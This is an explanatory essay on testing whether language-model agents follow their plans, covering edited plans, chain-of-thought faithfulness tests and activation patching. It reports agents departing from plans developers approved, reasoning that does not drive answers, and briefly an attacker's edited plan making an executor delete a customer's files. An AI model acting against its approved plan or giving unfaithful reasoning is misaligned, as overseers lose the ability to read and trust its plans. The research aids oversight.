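# Edited plans as out-of-distribution tests of whether language models follow plans

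## How plan-editing tests work and why unnatural plans are a problem

A language model working as an agent reads files, runs commands and acts on the results, often for a long time without anyone checking each action. Many such agents work from a plan, a written sequence of steps placed in the model's context before it acts. The planner is the model or person that writes the plan, and the executor is the language model that receives the plan and does the task. One model can fill both roles.

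People value plans partly because they can read them. A developer who approves a plan learns little from it if the executor works from something else, and in most systems nothing forces the executor to follow the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans in coding agents as merely advisory. At each step the model chooses an action based on its whole current context, where error messages, file contents and its own earlier reasoning can outweigh the plan.

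To test whether a language model follows a plan, researchers edit the plan and check whether the model's behavior changes with it. Observing an ordinary run is not enough, because a model that would have taken the same steps anyway looks the same as one that follows the plan. But removing or recombining parts of a plan may make it out-of-distribution, meaning rare or absent among the inputs the model ordinarily receives. The model's response may then be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary plans.

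### Four edits to one plan

Suppose a coding agent receives a report of a bug. Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and run the files of a software project, and its default instructions contain a plan much like this one:

1. Locate the code responsible for the bug.
2. Reproduce the bug by writing a test that fails.
3. Patch the code.
4. Validate the patch by running the test from step 2 again, along with new ones.

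The simplest edit deletes a step. For example, a tester removes step 2, which tells the executor to write a failing test, and counts how often the executor still writes one before changing the code. If the executor stops writing the tests, the tester concludes that the written step was causing it to write them. If it continues, it was apparently writing them by default.

A truncated plan leaves out every step after a certain point. If the example plan is cut after step 3, it no longer mentions validation. An executor that patches the code and submits it without validating seems to be following the truncated plan, while one that validates anyway seems not to have needed the missing steps.

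Rewriting a step changes the step's instruction but keeps the plan's length and order. For example, step 1 might now name the wrong file. The tester can then check whether the executor opens that file first. If it does, it very likely took the name from the plan.

A spliced plan joins parts of two or more separately written plans. The tester might take the step "rebuild the documentation pages" from a plan for another job and insert it between steps 2 and 3 of a bug-fix plan. If the executor stops fixing the bug to rebuild the documentation, the tester infers that it carries out plans line by line. If it skips the step, the tester infers that it checks the plan against the task or barely uses the plan.

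These are all manual edits that someone makes to a finished plan from outside. If the model's behavior changes with the edit, that counts as evidence that the plan matters, and if it doesn't, that counts against it. Interpreting either result requires a baseline for how closely models follow unedited plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out, with the plan available in context but not enforced. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects, the models completed every checkable step in the declared order in only 12 to 25 percent of runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, they did so in 42 to 68 percent. The criterion is strict, since one missed step fails the whole run. Still, the models were following their own unedited plans, so a tester who reports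 that a model ignored an inserted step also has to report how often it ignores ordinary ones.

An executor may also seem to ignore an edit because the edit never reached it. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user corrected the file paths in a plan and found that the agent still used the old ones. The reply was that manual edits did not always sync when agents executed a plan, so the agent may never have received the corrected paths.

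### Where the method comes from

Plan-editing tests grew out of earlier tests that edited a model's reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, contributes to the answer or merely accompanies a conclusion the model has already reached. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, then altered the samples in several ways.

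The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. This test ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Accuracy barely changed when a model paraphrased the opening of the reasoning, which was evidence against the idea that the exact wording carried hidden information.

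In a further test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether extra computation alone would help. It did not, and accuracy fell slightly on some tasks. They suggested that such a sequence may lie outside the model's training distribution, so this early work already raised the concern about unnatural text, though only in discussing one result. They also conceded that they could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, and so could not tell how much weight each test deserved.

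Lanham and colleagues expected their tests to carry over to methods in which a model devises a plan and then executes it. The logic does carry over, but the situation differs. They altered text that the model had written and put it back as the model's own words, which makes it a prefill (text that someone else places in the model's part of the context). A plan usually reaches the executing model as an instruction from outside. A strange sentence in an instruction calls for a different response than one in the model's own reasoning, so a result about edited reasoning needs further argument before it applies to edited plans.

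### Four reactions that mislead

Deleting step 2 from the plan leaves step 4 with an instruction to run a test that no step creates. An executor can react in several ways to the missing test instead of to the missing instruction.

An executor given an unnatural plan may ignore it and fall back on its usual routine. The tester then records that the executor does not use plans, even though it may follow coherent ones closely.

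A model may restore a step that was deleted from its plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted the step for writing reproduction tests, two of the four models they tested, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, still wrote such tests. The edited plan did affect both models, because they wrote the tests less consistently with it than with no plan at all. A model can even restore a step because it read the plan closely and noticed the gap.

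A model may distrust an unnatural plan, treating it as an error, a test or someone's tampering, and work more cautiously throughout. The tester then mistakenly attributes the change in behavior to the edited step.

Or the edit may derail the model. When the reproduction step was removed, DeepSeek-R1, one of the other two models, produced malformed commands in 349 cases, writing them as plain text until repeated errors ended the run. The same breakdown occurred in 413 cases when Liu and colleagues instead added a harmless final step, a summary of the changes. Because the failure followed both a deletion and an unrelated addition, it probably has little to do with reproducing bugs, although the success rate alone would make the reproduction step look vital.

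These mistakes can bias results in either direction. An executor that ignores or repairs an odd plan makes plans look weaker than they are, and one that breaks down makes them look stronger, so a tester cannot fix the problem by discounting every result by a fixed amount. Liu and colleagues added only steps relevant to fixing bugs, reasoning that with an incoherent step, nobody could tell poor compliance from a bad reaction to nonsense. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with the summary step suggests that relevance is not always enough. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that artificial changes to a model's reasoning can likewise understate or distort a sentence's influence, because they shift the distribution and set off error correction.

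Even a clean deletion changes more than the content of a history. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared a model's internal states with and without an earlier exchange about a plan. They note that the two histories also differ in length, the position of every later token and the shape of the conversation. In one run, they stripped the reasoning blocks from only one of the two histories, and the internal states differed measurably before the plan appeared, at a point where unedited histories match almost exactly. Only the editing could have caused this difference, though it was small (a cosine distance of about 0.02) and was measured in internal states, not actions.

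### Unnatural by what standard?

"Unnatural" is a comparison, and the answer depends on what the tester compares the plan with.

One standard for whether a plan is natural is whether the planner would write it for this task. If the planner is a model, a tester can judge a plan with no reproduction step by sampling a hundred plans for the same bug and counting how many also lack one. In SWE-agent, the planner is in effect whoever wrote the default instructions, and the plan is the same text every time, so every edit is unnatural by this standard, even a harmless change of wording.

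Another is what the executor has received in training and in use. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, but there is decent evidence about use, and it shows that what people give agents varies widely. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88 percent of them, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7 percent of the problems in two standard benchmarks. Those are requests rather than plans, but they show that terse instructions are normal. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also complained that under-specified plans led agents to misread goals and overlook constraints. One respondent quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) usually gives only the task details and sometimes has to specify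 the steps.

Hand-edited plans are ordinary by this standard too. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the keyboard shortcut for editing a plan in a text editor before work starts. It also advises users to skip the plan for a change they could describe in one sentence. Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026) introduces a planning agent that saves each plan as a file for the user to edit and then hand over.

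The remaining standard is the plan the executor would write itself. Liu and colleagues' runs without a plan are only a rough guide to this, because they show what each model does, not what it would write. Devstral-small mostly went through all four phases unprompted, GPT-5 mini often left out reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models largely went straight from locating the bug to patching it. A model also doesn't have one fixed way of planning. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the structured task list and the prose plans that the agent produced in each of 535 real coding sessions. The two agreed poorly, with an average F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.275. Some of the disagreement is measurement error, since about a fifth of the prose steps their software extracted in a checked sample were not in the text. But the two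 forms also serve different purposes. Agents tend to write the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose later, after they have read the code.

If step 2 of the earlier example is deleted and step 4 is reworded so that nothing refers to a missing test, SWE-agent's designers would not have written the resulting plan. A developer in a hurry might well have, and GPT-5 mini often works that way unprompted, but for Devstral-small the plan leaves out a habitual step. Truncating the original plan after step 3 brings it closer to the DeepSeek models' own habits, so by that standard the unedited plan is the less natural one.

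Test plans still need to be edited carefully. A script that deletes every second line can leave steps that no longer make sense, which a developer editing by hand would probably notice. But a bad response to a sparse plan sometimes shows how a model handles ordinary input, rather than a flaw in the test. Kim and colleagues found that realistic, sparse requests lowered the share of problems solved by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models.

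### On-policy text and resampling

Text is on-policy for a model if the model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues apply these terms to reasoning. They count a sentence as off-policy if a person wrote it or if it came from a different context, even if the same model wrote it there.

Testers usually get on-policy alternatives by resampling, which means having the model generate again from a chosen point and often keeping only the samples with a wanted property. In the example, the tester gives the planner the bug report and step 1, has it write the rest of the plan fifty times, and keeps the versions without a reproduction step. Each of these can serve as a counterfactual plan, an alternative used to test what the executor would have done had the plan been different. Unlike the plan with a line struck out, each is a plan the planner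 could have produced, and its last step is less likely to mention a test that does not exist. However, a planner that almost never omits the reproduction step will yield few such plans, or none.

Whether a plan is on-policy or off-policy depends on which model is meant. A plan resampled from the planner is on-policy for the planner but may be off-policy for an executor from another company. Off-policy text is a problem in edited reasoning because it appears where the model's own words would normally be. But most of the instructions an executor receives are written by someone else, so an off-policy plan is not a serious problem in itself. It matters more whether the executor ordinarily receives plans of that kind.

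## What an edited plan can tell us in theory

The executor's response to an edited plan can differ from its reliance on a step in the plans it ordinarily receives. How much they differ depends on how closely the edited plans resemble natural ones.

### The edit response and the natural contrast

Let X be the plan, and let Y be a score from 0 to 1 for what the executor does with it. For the bug-fixing agent, Y could be 1 if the executor writes a failing test before patching the code, and 0 otherwise. The task and the rest of the context stay the same.

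The edit response is the executor's average score on one fixed edited plan, x′:

E[Y | do(X = x′)]

The E stands for an average over repeated runs, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that someone set the plan to x′ instead of letting a planner write it. The tester measures the edit's effect by comparing this average with the average for the original plan.

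The natural contrast compares two groups of natural plans. The tester samples many plans from the usual planner, sorts them into those that have a property (a reproduction step, say) and those that lack it, and has the executor carry out both groups. The contrast is the difference between the two averages:

μ(P₁) − μ(P₀)

Here P₁ is the distribution of natural plans with the property, P₀ is the distribution of those without it, and μ is the executor's average score on plans from a distribution. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, define the same difference for human readers and call it the natural effect of a text's attribute. The difference weights each text by how often it occurs, so a plan that the planner never writes has no weight, but an edit response can depend entirely on how the executor handles such a plan.

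Researchers who explain the predictions of statistical models have disagreed over a similar pair of quantities. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Explanations that set the inputs from outside gave body mass index no credit, which is correct because the model never used it. Explanations that followed the natural correlations in the data did give it credit, because it varies with the inputs the model used. But setting inputs independently can mean testing the model on combinations of values that no person could have.

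Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to. On real loan data, the interventional explanations were much better at finding changes that lowered the predicted risk of default. In a simulated search for genes that affect a drug's action, where the model was only a tool for studying biology, the explanations that followed natural correlations found more of those genes.

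### Project Ariadne

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) measured an edit response in an agent's own reasoning rather than in a plan handed to an executor. An agent built on GPT-4o answered a question in numbered reasoning steps. Khanzadeh then replaced one step, an intervention written do(s_k = s′_k), and had the agent regenerate every later step and the answer. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity of the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the agent's faithfulness score was 1 minus that rating. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the answer barely changed despite a strong contradiction, because the reasoning had apparently not driven the answer.

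The violation rate was 92 percent for general knowledge, 96 percent for science and 20 percent for mathematics. In one case the procedure forced the agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and its final answer still scored 0.97 for similarity to the original. Khanzadeh uses the term "theater" for reasoning that can be changed like this with little effect on the answer.

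A separate "critic" model writes the replacement steps, given the original step and the kind of contradiction wanted, such as a reversed fact or a negated premise. The experiments used only one kind, a flip of the step's logic, and always at the first step. The procedure does not sample the replacement from the agent or check how likely the agent was to write it. The agent writes the later steps itself, but they continue from a sentence it might never have produced.

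Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. But an agent that overrules a false sentence has evidently read it, so the unchanged answer is poor evidence that its ordinary reasoning doesn't affect its answers. The results do indicate how this agent handles a contradiction inserted at the start, but only roughly, because the paper describes 500 queries and gives its overall violation rate, 77 percent, for 30 audited traces.

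### The edit is still a cause

An edit can cause the change that follows it even when the edited plan is out of distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue this for tests that remove words from a text classifier's input. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about the cause, because the input changed and the prediction changed with it. The model might have reacted differently if such inputs had been common in its training, but then it would have been a different model.

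They object to how people interpret the result. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words, then tests it by replacing the word with a mask, a placeholder symbol that never appeared in training. The classifier has to output something for the mask, but no training data showed it what to output. Its output, and therefore the test score, depends largely on accidents such as the random weights it started with, yet people take the score to show what the classifier learned about words.

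Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on inputs with most of the words removed, so that such inputs were no longer unfamiliar to them. This lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Someone testing a commercial executor usually can't retrain it, and a retrained executor would differ from the one people use.

### How large the error can be

Suppose a tester wants the average response to natural plans that lack a step, P₀, but has only edited plans, with distribution Q. For a response scored from 0 to 1, the error from using one in place of the other has a limit:

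|μ(Q) − μ(P₀)| ≤ TV(Q, P₀)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of plans. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no plan in common. It also equals the smallest amount of probability that must be moved between plans to turn P₀ into Q. The limit holds because the average score shifts most when the executor scores 0 on every plan that loses probability and 1 on every plan that gains it, and in that case the shift equals the amount moved.

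For example, suppose the natural plans that lack the step come in three versions, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The edited plans are A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2, and a new version, D, with 0.4. Turning the natural distribution into the edited one means moving 0.1 of the probability from A, 0.1 from B and 0.2 from C to D. The distance is the total moved, 0.4, so the test can be wrong by at most 0.4.

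If the two sets don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, since a score between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. The actual error may still be zero. Researchers who edit networks' internal states make a related distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence, but a tester can't determine from the bound alone which kind a plan edit has produced.

An experiment in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how much can vary where there is no overlap. It used classifiers built to agree with a known model on natural data but behave differently away from it. Each had a test accuracy of at least 99.5 percent, so natural data could not distinguish them. Yet explanations that relied on altered inputs could change significantly from one classifier to another.

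Edited and unedited plans usually don't overlap, because two plans rarely match word for word. Testers can get a tighter bound by describing plans more coarsely, for example by their steps and the order of those steps, and comparing how often each description occurs in the two groups. This works only if the description covers everything the executor reacts to. If the executor also reacts when a plan mentions a test that no step creates, and the description omits such mentions, the edited plans will look more natural than they are.

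Another option is to assume that models respond similarly to similar plans, so a small edit can have only a small effect. However, DeepSeek-R1 runs collapsed after Liu and colleagues added a harmless summary step, which gives reason to doubt that assumption.

The method in Text-Transport can partly correct for the difference between edited and natural plans. It weights each observed text by how much more common that text is in the target set than in the set at hand, so a plan three times as common among natural plans as among edited ones counts three times. It can't supply a response to a natural plan that has no counterpart among the edited ones, and it depends on good estimates of how common each text is. When Lin and colleagues tried it on human responses to hate speech, the normalized error was 0.351 for a simple baseline, 0.257 with estimates from a classifier, and 0.943 with estimates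 from the language model GPT-3.

### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Suppose an executor follows ordinary plans 90 percent of the time and plans it detects as odd 30 percent of the time. A tester edits a batch of plans, and the executor detects 60 percent of the edited plans as odd. The measured rate is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.54, which understates the executor's rate on ordinary plans by 36 percentage points. If the odd plans never occur naturally and the other edited plans have the same distribution as natural ones, the total variation distance between edited and natural plans is 0.6, so the error of 0.36 is within the bound.

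The tester would get the same 54 percent from an executor that followed every kind of plan 54 percent of the time. More runs would make the number more precise but wouldn't show which executor produced it. To tell the two executors apart, the tester needs separate results for odd and ordinary plans, or a comparison such as a four-arm design that varies a plan's content separately from its unnaturalness.

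Truncation can produce the opposite error. Suppose an executor solves 60 percent of its tasks with a complete plan and never uses the last step. Removing that step disrupts the executor's output format in 30 percent of runs, and all of those runs fail. If the disruption is equally likely on easy and hard tasks, success falls to 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The tester then wrongly attributes the 18-point drop to the loss of the step's content.

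Counting malformed outputs separately would reveal the problem here, because the success rate among well-formed runs is still 60 percent. But this correction works only if the disturbance is unrelated to task difficulty. If the disturbance mostly affects hard tasks, the well-formed runs will be an easier sample with an inflated success rate, which could hide a real contribution from the missing step.

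### The price of naturalness

Edits do have the advantage that they can isolate one element. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deleted one document from the ten that an agent had retrieved and replayed the run from that point. Everything before the deletion was identical, so the study attributed any later difference to the missing document alone. (If an agent's output varies by chance, this takes repeated replays.) Agents also normally receive lists of nine search results, so this edit isolates the document without making the input much less natural.

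Plans are harder, because their steps depend on each other. A tester can resample plans and keep those without a reproduction step. These are plans that a planner actually writes, but they will differ from the others in other ways too. The planner may have left out the step because it was writing a shorter plan, or because it treated the bug as trivial, in which case it may have left out validation too. If the executor then does less testing, the tester can't tell which omission caused this.

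Lin and colleagues discuss the same problem in ordinary writing, where optimism tends to come with positive emotion. The natural effect of optimism on readers therefore includes part of the effect of positive emotion. They still chose to study natural effects because the effect of optimism without positive emotion may be hard to interpret.

The same three researchers took up the alternative a year later. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define an isolated effect by giving both groups the same distribution of remaining text. In terms of plans, if r is everything in the plan apart from the step, the isolated effect is the average over r of

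Y(with the step, r) − Y(without the step, r)

Estimating this from natural texts requires overlap, which means that for any given remainder of the text, the probability that the step is present lies strictly between 0 and 1. The bug-fixing plan comes close to violating this, because natural plans whose last step reruns the test from step 2 will almost always contain step 2. A tester who wants to remove step 2 and keep the last step fixed has to make the plan by hand, and the last step then refers to a missing test. An edit therefore can't isolate a step that other steps rely on and also keep the plan natural, though it may do both for a step that nothing else mentions.

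Where natural plans do overlap, statistical weighting can balance the remaining text, but there is a trade-off here too. Suppose that among plans with a certain remainder, 2 percent lack the step. Each of those plans receives a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, and a few unusual runs can dominate the result. Describing the remainder more coarsely makes the weights less extreme but leaves out features that may matter. Lin and colleagues combine the two risks in a bound on the error from omitted features:

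error² ≤ σ² × ν² × C_Y² × C_D²

The term σ² is the average squared error in predicting the response from the description, and ν² is the average squared weight. The two C terms are the analyst's assumptions about how much the omitted features could explain. A more detailed description tends to lower σ² and raise ν².

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining predictions, nevertheless favors natural alternatives. It calls a model's behavior on unnatural inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation" and recommends generating realistic replacements with another model, though it concedes that someone then has to validate that model. If the usual planner generates the alternative plans, they are natural at least in the sense that they are plans it would write. But a filter still has to identify which plans lack the step. If it counts a plan that says "confirm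 the failure before changing anything" as having no reproduction step, the contrast between plans with and without the step will be too small.

A tester can also remove a step in several ways, and the model may respond differently to each. The tester can delete the line, delete it and reword the others, replace it with filler, or ask the planner for a plan without it. Epidemiologists have argued over the same ambiguity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of reducing obesity depends on whether people exercise or have liposuction, so a causal claim needs a specific intervention. The article objects that this requirement, taken strictly, would stop researchers from treating obesity as a cause at all. A plan tester can avoid both extremes by trying several ways of removing the step. If the results agree, the tester can reasonably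 speak of the effect of the step. If they don't, the report should name the method of removal.

### When the planner and executor share hidden reasoning

Natural plans can also mislead because of reasoning that isn't written in them. Suppose a model writes a plan and carries it out in the same session, with its earlier reasoning still in context. It decides that a bug is too simple to need a test, so it leaves the reproduction step out of the plan and later writes no test. In ordinary runs, plans without the step will then go with runs without tests, even if the model never used the plan after writing it, because the same judgment produced both.

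Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this kind of confounding with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can predict a prize with probability 1. But if someone without that knowledge simply opens box 1, the probability is

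P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

An expert's choice of where to look for a prize is evidence about where the prize is, but forcing the same choice provides no such evidence. Similarly, a plan that names a certain file may predict success in ordinary runs because the planner had already found the bug there. The prediction needn't hold when someone else inserts the file name.

Macar and colleagues give an example from a model's own reasoning about job applicants. A sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a negative decision 99 percent of the time but had very little causal effect on it, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

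A tester can remove this confounding by giving each sampled plan to a fresh executor that sees the task and the plan but none of the planner's reasoning, and by comparing plans written for the same task. Comparing within a task matters because models often settle on similar strategies unprompted. Liu and colleagues' agents, for example, went through standard phases without a plan. But if the executor normally sees the planner's reasoning, withholding it puts the executor in an unusual situation.

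A fresh executor also does not solve the problem of steps that occur together with other features, because hidden information can influence the wording of a text that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues had a model answer multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If plans behave similarly, a planner's unstated judgment that a bug is trivial could affect the tone and detail of every step. A fresh executor might respond to that tone and detail, and the tester would attribute the response to the missing reproduction step.

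### When the edited plan is the right input

Many testers aren't asking about ordinary plans, so much of the objection to editing doesn't apply to them. A company that lets developers correct an agent's plan, for example, needs to know whether the agent will act on the correction. An edited plan is the right input for that test, since a plan that the planner would have written anyway contains no correction. If the agent treats corrected plans as less reliable or quietly restores a deleted step, that isn't an artifact of the test, because developers will encounter the same behavior.

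The same argument covers mistakes and tampering. A planner will sometimes name the wrong file or leave out a necessary step, and it matters whether the executor follows the mistake or catches it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a test like this, using the reasoning text of a robot-control model. Swapping the objects named in that text reduced the success rate from 97.3 to 76.5 percent, even though the original instruction was intact. The researchers wanted to know how much corrupted reasoning reduces performance, so it doesn't matter that the model would not have written the corrupted version.

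Developers may also intend the model to use an edited text. *InT* (2026) presents a training method in which a model compares its reasoning with a reference solution, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement. The model then continues from the corrected step. The purpose is to produce better solutions for training, so the method depends on how the model continues from the edited text.

Defenders of editing can also cite evidence that an edit's effect need not come from strange text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a navigation model's reasoning while leaving the images, instructions and weights unchanged, and the model's performance collapsed. A second edit kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction in its conclusion, and the collapse was about as large. The paper treats this as proof that the model was following the reasoning and not merely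 copying words such as "right". That inference is shaky, because a model that copied the direction from the conclusion would also fail both tests. But the second edit is good evidence that strange text did not cause the collapse.

This defense does not justify every edit, because each question has its own set of relevant plans. A test of how executors handle human corrections should use corrections that people make, such as changed file names and reworded steps. The error bound also applies to this test, but the target is developers' corrected plans instead of the planner's plans. A test of planner errors should use errors that planners tend to make.

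Tampering is different because an attacker can choose any text, however unusual. One edited plan that makes an executor delete a customer's files proves that the attack is possible, even if no planner would have written that plan. A failed attempt proves much less, because the attacker can try another edit.

### Matching the test to the claim

Whether an edited plan is good evidence therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take this view of AI evaluation in general in *Measurement to Meaning*, drawing on a long tradition in psychological testing. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which is further from what the test measured. They add that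 a measurement that doesn't support a broad claim can still support a narrower one.

The executor in the first illustration followed 54 percent of the edited plans. It may also follow about half of developers' corrections, but only if the tester's edits resemble those corrections in whatever ways the executor responds to. It would be wrong to conclude that it follows about half of its ordinary plans, since it follows 90 percent of them.

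## The same problem in activation patching

Activation patching, one of the main tools for studying the inside of neural networks, faces a version of the same objection. It replaces part of a network's internal state with a value from another run to test what that part does. The patched state may be one the network never reaches on its own, much as an edited plan may be one that no planner would write. Researchers have proved that this problem occurs, measured it, and built a benchmark that identifies which patches worked for the wrong reason.

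### How patching works

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
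3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with those saved in step 1.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, that component probably helps it recall where a landmark is. Researchers repeat the third run for each component to find which ones have this effect.

A plan edit has the same form as activation patching, since the tester swaps one part, leaves the rest alone and attributes the difference to the swap. In a related comparison, Macar and colleagues liken a reasoning model's chain of thought to the activations in a single pass through a network, and they study sentences instead of activations.

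In the third run, one component holds a value from the Eiffel Tower prompt while its neighbors hold values from the Colosseum prompt. The later layers then process a mixture they were not trained to handle, so their output may be weak evidence of how the network normally answers.

### Early remedies

Some researchers made the second prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar name, as in the example above. In a test of factual recall, the apparent importance of certain layers peaked two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

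In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". With noise, one component seemed to hurt performance, although earlier work had found it helps. Its usual activity had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had broken it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because both prompts are then ordinary. But they call their evidence tentative and do not claim that the results with noise are illusory.

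Researchers often switched off a component of a network by setting its activation to zero or to its average. But the average may be unlike any activation the network produces on real inputs. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing explanations of a network's behavior, instead replaces the activation with one from a run on another, randomly chosen input.

Both remedies use natural ingredients, but neither guarantees that the combination is natural.

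### Two natural points can make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a center c. Take two natural points on the edge:

source = c + (r, 0)

target = c + (0, r)

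A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target produces

patched = c + (r, r)

The patched point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the center, or about 1.41 times the radius, so it lies outside the disc even though each of its coordinates is an ordinary value. More generally, if the source is c + (u₁, u₂) and the target is c + (v₁, v₂), the patched point falls outside whenever u₁² + v₂² > r².

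In this example, if someone picks both points uniformly at random from the disc, the patched point falls outside it only about 9 percent of the time. Swapping the other coordinate of the two edge points produces the center. The proof guarantees only that some patches will leave the disc if researchers try enough of them.

Among convex shapes, meaning those without holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem, because the range of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. In a disc, a large first coordinate restricts the second to a narrow range.

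### How far real patches stray

Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods on language models. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a few features and rebuilds it from them, so researchers can inspect or change the features. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space carry a chosen variable and swaps only the part of the activation along those directions.

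For each method, Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with the natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. Unlike the total variation distance in the error bound for edited plans, which measures only how much probability moves, this measure also captures how far it moves. All three methods produced distances above the baseline for natural activations, even mean-difference patching, which reliably changes behavior as intended. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or the conclusions people have drawn from them.

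### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence cannot affect the result. Suppose the next step in a network multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation changes the two outputs by 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. The new activation may never occur naturally, but the next step gives the same output. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless.

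They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after a patch. Their example is a small circuit that sums the outputs of three units and predicts "class A" if the total is positive. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and passes the result on only if it is positive. The patch adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input from class B.

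| Input | Activation | Third unit's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 |
| Class B, first case, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The circuit now outputs "class A", as a researcher would have hoped. But the other two units are inactive, so the output comes entirely from a unit that never activates on natural inputs.

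As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the patched point to the nearest mixture of natural class-A points. The third unit stopped activating and the answer was no longer "class A". They take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. The check is weaker than it looks because the nearest mixture, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not a natural class-A point either.

A patch can also seem harmless in every context a researcher tests and still produce an unintended output in another. Grant and colleagues extend their circuit so that the same patch gives the intended answer when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but a third, unrelated answer when the signal is above 0.75. Without the patch, the signal would have to reach 1 to produce that third answer. Researchers can't test every context, so they can only show that a patch is harmless in the ones they tested.

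The harm also depends on the claim. In slides for a talk on the work, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. The patched circuit supports the first claim but not the second, because it shows only that the third unit can produce the answer.

### Keeping patches closer to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss to DAS training. It penalizes the patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is supposed to create.

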